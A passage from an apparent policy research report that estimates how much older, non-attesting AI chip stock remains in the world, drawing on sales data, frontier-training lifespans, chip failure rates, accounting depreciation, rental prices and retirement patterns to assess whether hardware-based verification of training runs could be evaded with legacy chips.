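| A100, A800 (cannot attest) | 1.02 million | 0.32 million | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| H800, H20 (unsettled) and TPUv4, TPUv4i, MI250X (probably cannot attest) | 1.95 million | 0.39 million | 2.1% | 3.9% |
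| H100, H200 (usually off) | 4.3 million | 4.3 million | 24% | 28% |
| B200, B300 (usually off) | 2.5 million | 6.4 million | 35% | 63% |
| Newer TPU, Trainium, Instinct and Ascend designs (unclassified) | 10.9 million | 6.7 million | 37% | 100% |

The A100 and A800 have a small share because few were sold by today's standards and each counts as only about a third of an H100. Measured against the round figure of 15 million, they make up about 2%, and the H100 and H200 about 29%.

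How we define legacy stock changes the answer far more than any uncertainty about growth. If it includes only chips that certainly cannot attest, the second premise was close to true by the end of 2025. If it also includes the H100 and H200, on the assumption that nearly all owners leave the feature off, the legacy stock is about fifteen times as large, and at g = 2.5 its share would take more than three and a half years to fall from 28% to 1%.

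Even that calculation is generous, because it counts every chip sold after the H200 as attesting, when most Blackwell owners probably leave the feature off too. Under the definition that matters for claims about training runs, legacy stock probably made up at least 63% of the computing power in the table in late 2025, apart from an unknown number of chips with the mode on. The figure could have been close to 100%, depending on other makers' chips. Legacy chips were also still on sale, so by this definition dilution had not begun.

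Counting in H100-equivalents makes the stock of H20s look small. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in China, more than all the A100s and A800s in the table, but each counts as about 15% of an H100, so together they amount to only 0.22 million H100-equivalents. An inspector who has to find and examine each chip would face a larger task than the H20's 1.2% share suggests.

National shares can also differ greatly from the world average. In Epoch AI's data on chip imports, which Bogaart and colleagues summarize, China accounts for about 10% of the world's computing power since 2022 and the United States for 72%. If all the A800s, H800s and H20s stayed in China, their share of computing power there is about ten times their share of the world total. The national share may be more relevant for an agreement between states.

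Smuggling makes national figures less certain. Trade data in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. At an average H100 price of $25,000, that would be about 120,000 chips.

### The shares in late 2026

Epoch AI last updated its sales database on November 24, 2026. The newer growth figures can be used to extend the January table. By the end of September 2025, makers had sold about 16.5 million H100-equivalents, including 3.9 million in the last three months. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, makers sold about 28 million more by the end of September 2026, for a total of about 45 million. Multiplying 16.5 million by Li's 2.6-fold growth gives 43 million, close enough to suggest that the estimate is sound.

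The A100s and A800s in the table make up about 0.7% of the 45 million total. Adding the H800, the H20 and the early designs from other makers raises the share to about 1.6%, and adding the H100 and H200 raises it to about 11%. All three shares have fallen by more than half in about a year, even with no chips retired. The real figure for the H100 and H200 is probably slightly higher, because Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell H200s in China during 2026.

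Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPUs to Google in a single fiscal quarter of 2026, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents (about 800,000 chips), according to Epoch AI. That quarter's shipments had about six times the computing power of all the A100s and A800s in the sales table.

It also shows a weakness in the argument. TPUs probably made up about a fifth of the computing power that makers added that quarter, and it is unclear whether inspectors could use attestation on them. If they could not, and TPUs kept that share of new production, f in the formula would be 0.2. The legacy share would level off at 20%, even if every owner of a new Nvidia chip turned attestation on.

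### What the sales data leave out

The largest known omission is the A100s sold before 2022. Nvidia began shipping the chip in June 2020, but Epoch AI starts its Nvidia data in 2022, reasoning that later sales make up the great majority of the stock. This is reasonable for estimating the world total, but it leaves out about a year and a half of sales from the group of chips that the sunset argument is about.

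The earlier Nvidia series gives a rough idea of how many Ampere chips are missing from the sales table. It puts Ampere's computing power at 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2024. An A100 performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so this equals about 2.6 million A100s, or 0.83 million H100-equivalents. The sales table has only 1.02 million A100s and A800s. It implies that Ampere made up about 9% of the Nvidia computing power installed at the end of 2024, compared with 21% in the earlier series.

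The missing years explain only part of this gap. The earlier series puts Ampere sales before 2022 at about 1 million A100s. Adding them would raise the sales table's count to about 2 million. The remaining 0.6 million or more must come from differences in method. The disagreement is specific to Ampere, since both sources give about 3 million Hopper chips by the same date.

One possible cause is that, in the earlier series, Epoch AI assumed GPU prices fall by 30% a year, so the same revenue represents more chips each year. In the sales table, it used a fixed price range of $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100. The earlier method may also count some resold chips twice when they reappear in another cluster.

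A cautious verifier would plan for 2 million to 3 million Ampere chips, not 1 million. Even 3 million would amount to about 0.95 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 2% of the estimated total for September 2026. With the omitted chips included, Ampere's share would therefore fall below 1% about a year later at most. The omission matters more for absolute capability, because inspectors may have to find two or three times as many chips as the sales table suggests.

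The Volta chips are also missing from the sales table, but they add little. In the earlier series they total 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s at the same precision. Gaming cards are a larger gap. Epoch AI leaves them out of its Nvidia counts, although some AI developers use them. It also rounds sales of the L40, a less powerful data center GPU, down to zero.

#### Chips sold and chips in service

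The database covers chips that makers have delivered, and Epoch AI does not subtract those that have since failed or been scrapped, so the old stock looks larger than it is. A delay between sale and installation has the opposite effect, because the newest chips count towards the total before they are in use.

The installation delay probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year, about 16 million were in operation if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The H100 and H200 made up about 22% of the computing power sold, but about 26% of the computing power in operation if the delay was one quarter, and 33% if it was two.

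A delay of τ years multiplies an old chip type's share by about g^τ, provided those chips are all installed. At g = 2.5, a three-month delay raises the share by about a quarter. The whole decline then happens three months later, at the same rate.

#### How accurate the counts are

Nvidia discloses its revenue but seldom the number of chips it sells, so most of the counts are estimates. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to split Nvidia's AI hardware revenue by chip type, then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. For most entries, the 90% confidence interval runs from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

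The Hopper and Blackwell figures can be checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's numbers would raise the world total by nearly 1 million H100-equivalents and lower the H100 and H200 share from 24% to 21%.

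The estimates for makers other than Nvidia are weaker. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium, and no revenue model supports its intervals for Huawei. Errors in these estimates mostly affect the unclassified group and the world total. If these makers' chips provided only half the computing power the table lists for them, the A100 and A800 would still have made up only 2.2% of the total in late 2025.

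## How long frontier developers keep training on one chip design

Epoch AI found that, for designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. Developers mostly stop training on a chip because they can buy something better, so this figure is weak evidence about what old chips can still do. Frontier companies also keep older chips for other work, such as running finished models for customers.

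### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI defines a chip design's frontier lifespan as the time from its release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. A frontier model is one of the ten largest by training compute when it is published.

The researchers found these dates by combining a database of notable AI models with a database of hardware. They left out gaming cards, which they consider less relevant to future large training runs. In the four cases where a developer trained one model on several designs, they counted every design. This gave them 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs.

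A design still in use has no end date yet, so the researchers excluded any design used to train a frontier model from the last seven months. They chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were shorter. The rule removed two designs and left twelve completed lifespans.

The results are split at the V100 because training became more concentrated afterwards. Developers trained an average of 2.1 frontier models on each design before the V100, and 9.3 on each design from the V100 onward.

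| Models counted | Chip designs | Completed lifespans | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Frontier | Before the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| Frontier | All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |
| All notable | V100 and newer | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3 to 6.5 years |

The last row covers every notable model in the database, with a cutoff of six months instead of seven. Its median is lower because it includes unpopular designs that developers soon abandoned. The maximum matters more for the sunset argument. A design with a lifespan of 6.5 years must have come out by mid-2020, more than two years before the H100, so it probably cannot attest.

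### Sources of error

Five lifespans is a small sample. If they were independent random draws, the true median would be outside their range only if all five fell on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The range of 2.3 to 4.5 years would therefore be roughly a 94% confidence interval for the median. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the same few companies chose all of these chips during the same boom.

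Developers often announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the measured lifespans slightly too long. Leaving out designs still in use has the opposite effect, because if two designs come out on the same day, the one developers drop first enters the data first. Developers could also return to a design that Epoch AI considers finished, since about one gap in twenty has been longer than the cutoff.

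Some developers do not disclose their hardware, and Epoch AI reports that it identified the chips for 64 of 88 frontier models. For 15 of the other 24, none of the plausible designs would have changed the results, which leaves nine uncertain cases. Epoch AI expects these to have little effect, but a lifespan depends entirely on the last model trained on a design, so a single late model with undisclosed hardware could lengthen one of the five lifespans by a year or more. The same study elsewhere gives a count of 149 models instead of 88. Its averages per design imply about 80 model-chip pairings, so 88 is probably closer to the data behind the lifespans.

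### Why developers move to newer chips

Electricity is one reason to replace a chip that still works, because a developer whose data center has a fixed power supply can do much more computation with newer chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists server power per chip as about 810 watts for an A100, 1,275 for an H100 and 1,833 for a GB200. Dividing each chip's H100-equivalent rating by its power figure gives the GB200 about 3.5 times as much computation per watt as the A100, and 1.8 times as much as the H100.

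Clusters of older chips also fall behind in size. The largest AI data center has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and few owners would expand an existing cluster with an outdated chip design.

Under the top-ten definition, chips can also reach the end of their frontier lifespan without losing any of their abilities, as the training compute needed to enter the top ten rises. If that threshold grows fivefold a year, like the training compute of frontier language models in general, it will grow about 530-fold in 3.9 years. A cluster that once trained a top-ten model could then repeat the same run in the same time, but the run would use only about one five-hundredth of the compute needed.

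All of this applies to developers who can choose their chips. A developer who cannot buy new chips may have only old ones to use, and someone hiding a training run might accept a slower run and a higher electricity bill to avoid attestation. Petrie and Aarne reasonably use lifespans like these to estimate when new security hardware would displace old chips among openly competing companies, but such lifespans are a poor guide to what an evader would use.

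### Developers with limited access to new chips

The best-documented cases come from China, where American export controls restrict the supply of chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 models with 2,788,000 GPU-hours on H800s, according to Allen's testimony to the US House science committee. It used 2,048 of these chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*, so the training would have taken about 57 days. Even at an H100's full 8-bit speed, that many GPU-hours would amount to only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total. DeepSeek thus produced a well-known model without a cluster of frontier size.

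Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model on H800s stockpiled before an export ban took effect in late 2023, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). Two years after the ban, the model outperformed OpenAI's and Anthropic's then-current models on several standard tests. Developers can therefore keep training competitive models on chips already delivered after sales of those chips stop.

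Neither case proves that a constrained developer keeps a design longer than usual. Hopper chips date from late 2022, so the H800 was at most about three years old when Moonshot released the model, less than the median frontier lifespan.

The evidence for continued training on A100s is weaker. TechSpot reports that Chinese developers have increasingly trained models on rented clusters abroad since April 2025, when the United States tightened controls on the H20. The A100 was nearly five years old by then, past the longest frontier lifespan in Epoch AI's data. But TechSpot describes the chips only as "families related to the H100 and A100 lines", so it is unclear how much of the training used A100s.

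Reports conflict on which chips were used to train more recent Chinese models. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior American official alleges that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips and would remove technical signs that it had used American hardware. DeepSeek denied using Blackwell chips and said it was training its next model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* The 2026 Tom's Hardware report also describes DeepSeek training V4 on Ascend chips. However, Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform, notes that DeepSeek's own documentation does not disclose any training on Ascend.

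If DeepSeek's account is correct, H800s helped to train a strong model more than three years after Hopper's release. The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places the model about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. If the official is correct, DeepSeek moved to newer chips when it could get them, much as an American company would. The allegation about removing evidence also suggests that the gaps in Epoch AI's hardware data are not random, because developers with restricted chips have the strongest reason not to disclose them.

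The dispute over Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, is similar. The Next Web reports that Moonshot trained it on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Unnamed sources identify the chips as H200s. Alibaba denies that they were H200s but has not denied the deal. The American government says that Moonshot also bought Blackwell systems and rented computing power abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

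Chinese chips have not yet ended demand for older Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented. The best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large models on them. Pre-training is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. Old Nvidia chips may therefore be more useful than new domestic ones to a Chinese developer that cannot get Blackwell chips.

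### Other frontier work on older clusters

Final training runs use only part of a developer's computing power. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and development and inference (running finished models), according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the total, and the frontier lifespan describes only that portion.

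Developers have reasons to keep older chips. Epoch AI says that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years. Epoch AI's model of that fleet at the end of 2025 has about 1.5 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip, although the faster Blackwells supply over 60% of the computing power. Epoch AI inferred this mix from Nvidia's overall sales, not from an inventory of OpenAI's chips.

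#### Colossus 1

Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, has switched from one kind of frontier work to another. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) traces its growth from 25,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in February 2025. The owner, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, added about 30,000 B200s in July 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use the entire site, and Epoch AI assumes that this use began in June.

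Anthropic appears to use the site mainly for inference. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* presents the new capacity as a benefit for paying Claude subscribers and does not mention training there. It does not rule out training, though, and Anthropic trains Claude partly on Nvidia GPUs.

Musk said SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2" before leasing out Colossus 1, as quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the newer site's B200s and B300s provide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, four times as much as Colossus 1.

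Press reports give technical reasons for the move. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to two newer campuses more than ten miles away, because of delays, aging network equipment and the mix of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, drawing on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset, explains that in a large training run all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next, so fast chips wait for slow ones. Mirae Asset put the company's utilization at 11%, compared with 40% or more at Google and Meta. Inference needs much less coordination, so a mixed cluster suits it better.

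These problems come from combining old chips with new ones. They do not prevent training on the old chips alone, so someone hiding a run on a uniform stock of old chips would not face them. The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, and in February 2025, before the B200s arrived, the owner reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at the site. Even at 11% utilization, 150,000 H100s would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, half of Grok 4's total.

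The contract also suggests that H100s will remain useful for longer than the median frontier lifespan. Anthropic has agreed to pay for capacity at both Colossus sites until May 2029, according to a SpaceX securities filing that Willison quotes. The H100 will then be about six and a half years old. However, either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

#### Inference as part of training

Old chips used for inference can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Producing the attempts is inference, which can run on different chips from those that update the model. DeepSeek also divided the training of *DeepSeek-V4* by field, first training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then using them as teachers for a single model. A developer could give some of this work to an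 older cluster and name only the main cluster's chips when it published the model. Epoch AI's method would then underestimate the older design's frontier lifespan.

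## Wear, accounting depreciation and rental prices

"Depreciation" can mean that chips break, that companies spread a chip's cost over several years in their accounts, or that chips lose market value. A chip leaves the legacy stock only when it breaks permanently or its owner scraps it. Published fault counts suggest that no more than about 3% to 5% of data center GPUs fail permanently each year, so most would still work after eight years. The largest owners assume five to six years of use in their accounts, and Microsoft has kept GPU models in service in its cloud for seven to nine years after launch.

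### How often chips fail

Operators count interruptions to training carefully, because one fault can stop a whole job, but many interruptions leave every chip intact.

The best-known case is Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Morphlux* (2025) attributes 30% of the failures to faulty GPUs. That is about 126 faults, or 5.2% of the chips per year if each fault struck a different chip. Meta listed faults in the chips' memory separately.

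*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and 32% of them came from the GPUs' memory, processors or temperature sensors. Assuming eight GPUs per server, these faults hit about 3.3% of the GPUs per year. Another 18% came from devices on the PCIe connection, which links the parts of a server. Some of those devices were GPUs, and if all of them were, the rate would be 5.2%.

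Fault rates also depend on how hard the owner works the chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compared two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s. The first had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the second had 2.34. Technicians also swapped GPUs about three times as often in the first cluster, and the researchers suspect that its jobs were more demanding. The first cluster's failure rate also varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 over a year, partly because of a driver bug and bad network links, which don't destroy chips.

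### Which faults operators can repair

Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, recorded ten GPU errors in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s. At that rate, errors would hit about 13% of the chips in a year. But the standard fix was to restart the program in two cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the server in two, none of which involves replacing a chip.

Chips can also repair some of their own memory. An A100 has spare memory rows, and after an uncorrectable error it can substitute one for the faulty row. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines this on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Over 855 days, Delta's 848 Ampere GPUs logged 63,253 errors, about 60% of them from a single faulty GPU. Only six GPUs had uncorrectable double-bit memory errors, and spare-row repair failed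 on four. The researchers think staff probably replaced the GPUs in both groups. If the groups didn't overlap, ten GPUs were lost, or about 0.5% a year.

That figure is probably too low for a training fleet, because it covers only memory defects and Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time. H100s may also fail more often than A100s. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from interrupted training, cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s. The H100s had more than twice as much memory, which may explain part of the difference.

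The share of failures that a simple restart can fix varies widely. *Leto* cites 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The rest require a reset, a repair or a replacement, and the part that needs replacing is often not the GPU. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 servers that kept causing failures. GPUs were the cause in 28% of the diagnosed cases, ordinary memory modules in 21% and PCIe faults in 15%. When another part fails, the owner can replace it or move the GPUs to a different server.

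Failure rates for whole systems can overstate how many chips are lost. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% per month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. If every such failure destroyed a chip, a fleet losing 5% a month would shrink by almost half in a year.

### Survival after five and eight years

If chips fail permanently at a constant yearly rate d, the fraction still working after t years is exp(−dt), the same term as in the share formula. The table counts every recorded fault as a permanent failure, which overstates the losses.

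| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Working after 5 years | Working after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, memory defects only | 0.5% | 98% | 96% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, GPU faults | 3.3% | 85% | 77% |
| Titan supercomputer, first failures | 3.6% | 84% | 75% |
| Llama 3, faulty GPUs | 5.2% | 77% | 66% |
| *GATE*'s assumption | 30% | 22% | 9% |

The Titan figure covers an unusually long period. Titan ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019 with older Nvidia GPUs. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes data in which 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, or 22%, had at least one serious failure. That is about 3.6% a year over nearly seven years. The true rate was somewhat higher, because some of the GPUs were replacements that ran for less time.

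*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a far higher failure rate from the same machine. It converts an average time to failure of 2.8 years into a rate of 0.3 a year. At that rate, about 88% of the GPUs would have failed within seven years, four times the share in the data. The average probably covers only the GPUs that failed, not the majority that were still working when the laboratory shut Titan down.

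The constant failure rate is a simplification. On Delta, most of the serious memory faults appeared during initial testing, so a chip that survives its first months may be less likely to fail than the average rate implies. Failures could also become more common as chips age, and there is little public evidence on chips that have been used heavily for more than seven years.

Even so, these rates are well below the rate Epoch AI assumed in its earlier series on Nvidia chips, so more A100s have probably survived than that series implies. If 2 million Ampere chips fail at 3.3% a year, 1.7 million will still work in five years. With world computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, failures at this rate mean the old stock's share falls to 1% only about two months sooner.

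### Useful lives in company accounts

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the server's expected useful life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profit, even though the chip is the same.

Large technology companies used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, especially in AI. It also took charges of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. In the same reporting season, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Microsoft and Alphabet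 use six years, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Wallstreetcn also lists six for Meta, but Cooper's figure of five and a half is more specific and probably correct. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, used six years when it listed its shares in 2025.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, argues that these lives are too long. In late 2025 he called the practice a common form of fraud and estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. For comparison, Wallstreetcn puts the combined depreciation of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion a year.

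*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarizes three replies from the research firm Alpine Macro. First, better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Second, running finished models often does not require the latest hardware, so more old chips can do the work of fewer new ones, and Google still fully uses TPUs that are seven to eight years old. Third, Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get, and the black market will continue to supply them.

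Cooper replies that, in accounting, a useful life is the time a company expects to use an asset, so two companies can give the same server different lives without either being wrong. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should subtract the expected sale price from the cost it depreciates. A company whose estimate is too long must eventually report a loss, as Amazon's charges show.

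Rajgopal objects that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment doesn't pay off. Alpine Macro's evidence is therefore stronger on how long chips stay in use than on whether profits are overstated.

The outcome of this dispute matters little to the sunset argument. If Burry is right, the chips lose value faster than the accounts show, but they still exist and become cheaper for anyone who wants to train a model in secret. The useful lives in the accounts do offer weak evidence of when the companies expect to replace their servers, though they cover ordinary servers as well as GPUs.

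### Rental prices from the peak to late 2026

A GPU's hourly rental price is the best public indicator of its market value. Resale prices depend on the future rents buyers expect, and Rajgopal notes that few used AI chips are resold, so resale prices swing with shortages and gluts.

| Date | Chip | Price per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the 2023–24 shortage | H100 | Over $8 | Reported rental rate |
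| December 17, 2025 | H100 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index |
| December 17, 2025 | A100 | $1.35 | Silicon Data index |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Index of completed rentals |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| November 28, 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price |

The peak and the 2025 figures are from *AI Chip Lifespans*, an essay by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's technology policy center, CITP. The October prices are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November price is from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 rents fell by about three quarters from the peak, then rose by about 30% in ten months. The size of the rise is uncertain because the two indices may cover different providers and contracts, but H100 and H200 prices were also rising in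 the last week of November.

The cheapest listings are a poor substitute for an index. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed H100s from $0.158 an hour in September 2026, about a seventeenth of the rental price in the October index. It showed A100s from $0.13 an hour. Neither is likely to be a typical price.

Kshirsagar wrote near the bottom of the market, in response to Nvidia's claim that old chips get resold. He argues that there are too few buyers of used chips to absorb what Nvidia sells, which was over $115 billion a year for data centers alone. A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and pushes down the price of the previous one before the market has absorbed it. Buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, so most of them are companies that have old chips of their own to sell. In his view, rental prices had already fallen to little more than running costs.

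The 2026 prices count against much of this argument. Kshirsagar expected H100s to become uneconomic in data centers short of power once Blackwell chips were plentiful. H100 rents rose in 2026 even though Nvidia had shipped millions of Blackwell chips by then. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that a single customer can take more than 200,000 older chips at once. But rents do not establish that the resale market is deep, because cloud companies can earn well from their own H100s even if few outsiders could buy and run them. A fall in demand for AI could also bring back the low prices of 2025.

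In 2025, an A100 rented for 64% of the price of an H100, although it has only about a third of the computing power. Kshirsagar takes the narrow gap as a sign that both prices had collapsed to the level of running costs. Another explanation is that many renters do not need the H100's extra speed, which would also make the A100 worth keeping for longer.

### When an owner retires a working chip

The price an owner once paid for a chip is irrelevant to whether the chip should stay in service. In a data center with space and power to spare, it is worth keeping as long as

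hourly rent × share of hours rented > electricity + space + upkeep

An eight-GPU A100 server in IBM's Vela cluster draws at most 6 kilowatts, or 0.75 kilowatts per GPU (*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, 2024). The chip is rated at 400 watts (*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, 2022), and the rest goes to processors, memory, fans and networking. With cooling, the total is about 1 kilowatt per GPU.

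Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, space costs $0.20 an hour for each kilowatt, and upkeep costs $0.07 an hour. Running the A100 then costs $0.35 an hour. At the December 2025 rent of $1.35, its income would cover its running costs if customers rented it for just over a quarter of the time. By this estimate, rents were well above running costs even near the low point, contrary to Kshirsagar's reading.

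#### Scarce chips and scarce power

The calculation changes when a data center has no power to spare, because old chips then use power that new ones could use. Suppose the owner has 1 megawatt, enough for 1,000 A100s or about 420 B200s. The fully rented A100s earn about $1,000 an hour after running costs. Each B200 costs about $2 an hour, assuming running costs of $0.80 an hour and a purchase price of $50,000, including its share of the server and network, spread over five years. At a rent of $9.52 an hour each, the B200s would earn about $3,100 an hour after these costs, so the owner should replace the A100s.

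The result depends heavily on the B200's rent. If it fell below about $4.40 while the A100's stayed the same, the A100s would earn more. The owner must also be able to buy B200s. During a shortage, owners keep old chips because the alternative may be an empty rack. Scarce chips therefore prolong the life of old hardware, but scarce power shortens it if new chips are available.

Kshirsagar's version of the power argument assumes a much larger gap between generations, citing an index that rates Blackwell as roughly 25 times as efficient. The GB200 delivers only 1.8 times the H100's computing power per watt, based on Epoch AI's server power figures. The 25-fold figure may hold for some inference jobs, but it exaggerates the general pressure to replace H100s.

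Scarce power also does not by itself remove chips from the world's stock. An A100 that is not worth keeping in a crowded data center could still earn about $1 an hour above running costs somewhere with spare electricity, so its owner has a reason to sell it. Scrapping it makes sense only when no buyer with power and space could cover its running costs. Even then, someone hiding a training run might run such chips at a loss.

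### Observed service lives

Cloud companies announce when they will retire a type of machine, and these dates are direct evidence of how long they keep old GPUs. Microsoft's Azure announced that it would retire its machines with Nvidia K80, P100 and P40 GPUs in August and September 2023, and one series with V100s in September 2025. These dates fell about seven to nine years after the chips' launches, according to *On GPU Depreciation*, a post by Ornn Compute, a company that trades in computing power.

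If later designs last as long as earlier ones, cloud companies will retire the A100 between 2027 and 2029, and the H100 between late 2029 and late 2031. Each design would then be in use for seven to nine years after launch, which is longer than the median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years and the useful lives in the companies' accounts. Individual chips are usually in service for less time, because cloud companies keep buying a design after its launch. An A100 bought in 2023 would be four to six years old at retirement.

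Public supercomputers have similar lifespans, typically five to seven years according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025). They stay on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines for only 1.4 years on average, so most of them do most of their work after dropping off it.

Chips can keep working elsewhere after a cloud provider retires the service that used them. A year after Azure's retirement date for its V100 machines, GPUTable still listed V100s for rent, from $0.053 an hour. Mentions in research papers also suggest that older chips stay in use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that mentions of the V100 in AI papers will fall by 34% in 2026 and mentions of the P100 by 36%, while the K80 has almost disappeared. Mentions of the A100 are steady at about 15,300, more than for the H100 and H200 combined. Papers appear months after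 the work they describe, so actual use may be declining faster.

### Where retired chips go

Many chips stay with the same owner and move to easier work. Nvidia describes chips that first train models, then run them, and finally do general scientific computing. Others go to smaller cloud companies, universities or buyers abroad. Some supply spare parts that can keep other old servers running, and the rest go to recyclers.

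Some of these chips are likely to end up in China. SMM (2026), a Shanghai commodity-price publisher, launched an index of Chinese computing rents in September 2026. It covers the A100, H100 and H20, along with Huawei's Ascend 910B and a gaming card, so China has an active rental market for chips that Nvidia can no longer freely sell there. The index does not distinguish chips that arrived before the export controls from those that arrived later, second-hand or through smugglers.

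Public records rarely show what happens to an individual chip. Amazon's accounting charges for retiring equipment early, for example, do not show whether the company scrapped the equipment or sold it. An inspector who subtracted every retired chip from the legacy stock would miss any that were sold. It is safer to count each chip until its owner shows that it was destroyed.

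## What the old data center chips could still train and run

One million A100s, about as many as Epoch AI's sales table lists, could perform roughly 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, although these chips make up only about 0.7% of the world's computing power. Nobody is likely to gather a million of them, but 100,000 could do more computation in 100 days than Anthropic needed to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and 10,000 could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3.

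### From a million chips to ten thousand

An A100 performs up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. At 40% utilization, a million of them give:

10⁶ × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.08 × 10²⁷ FLOP

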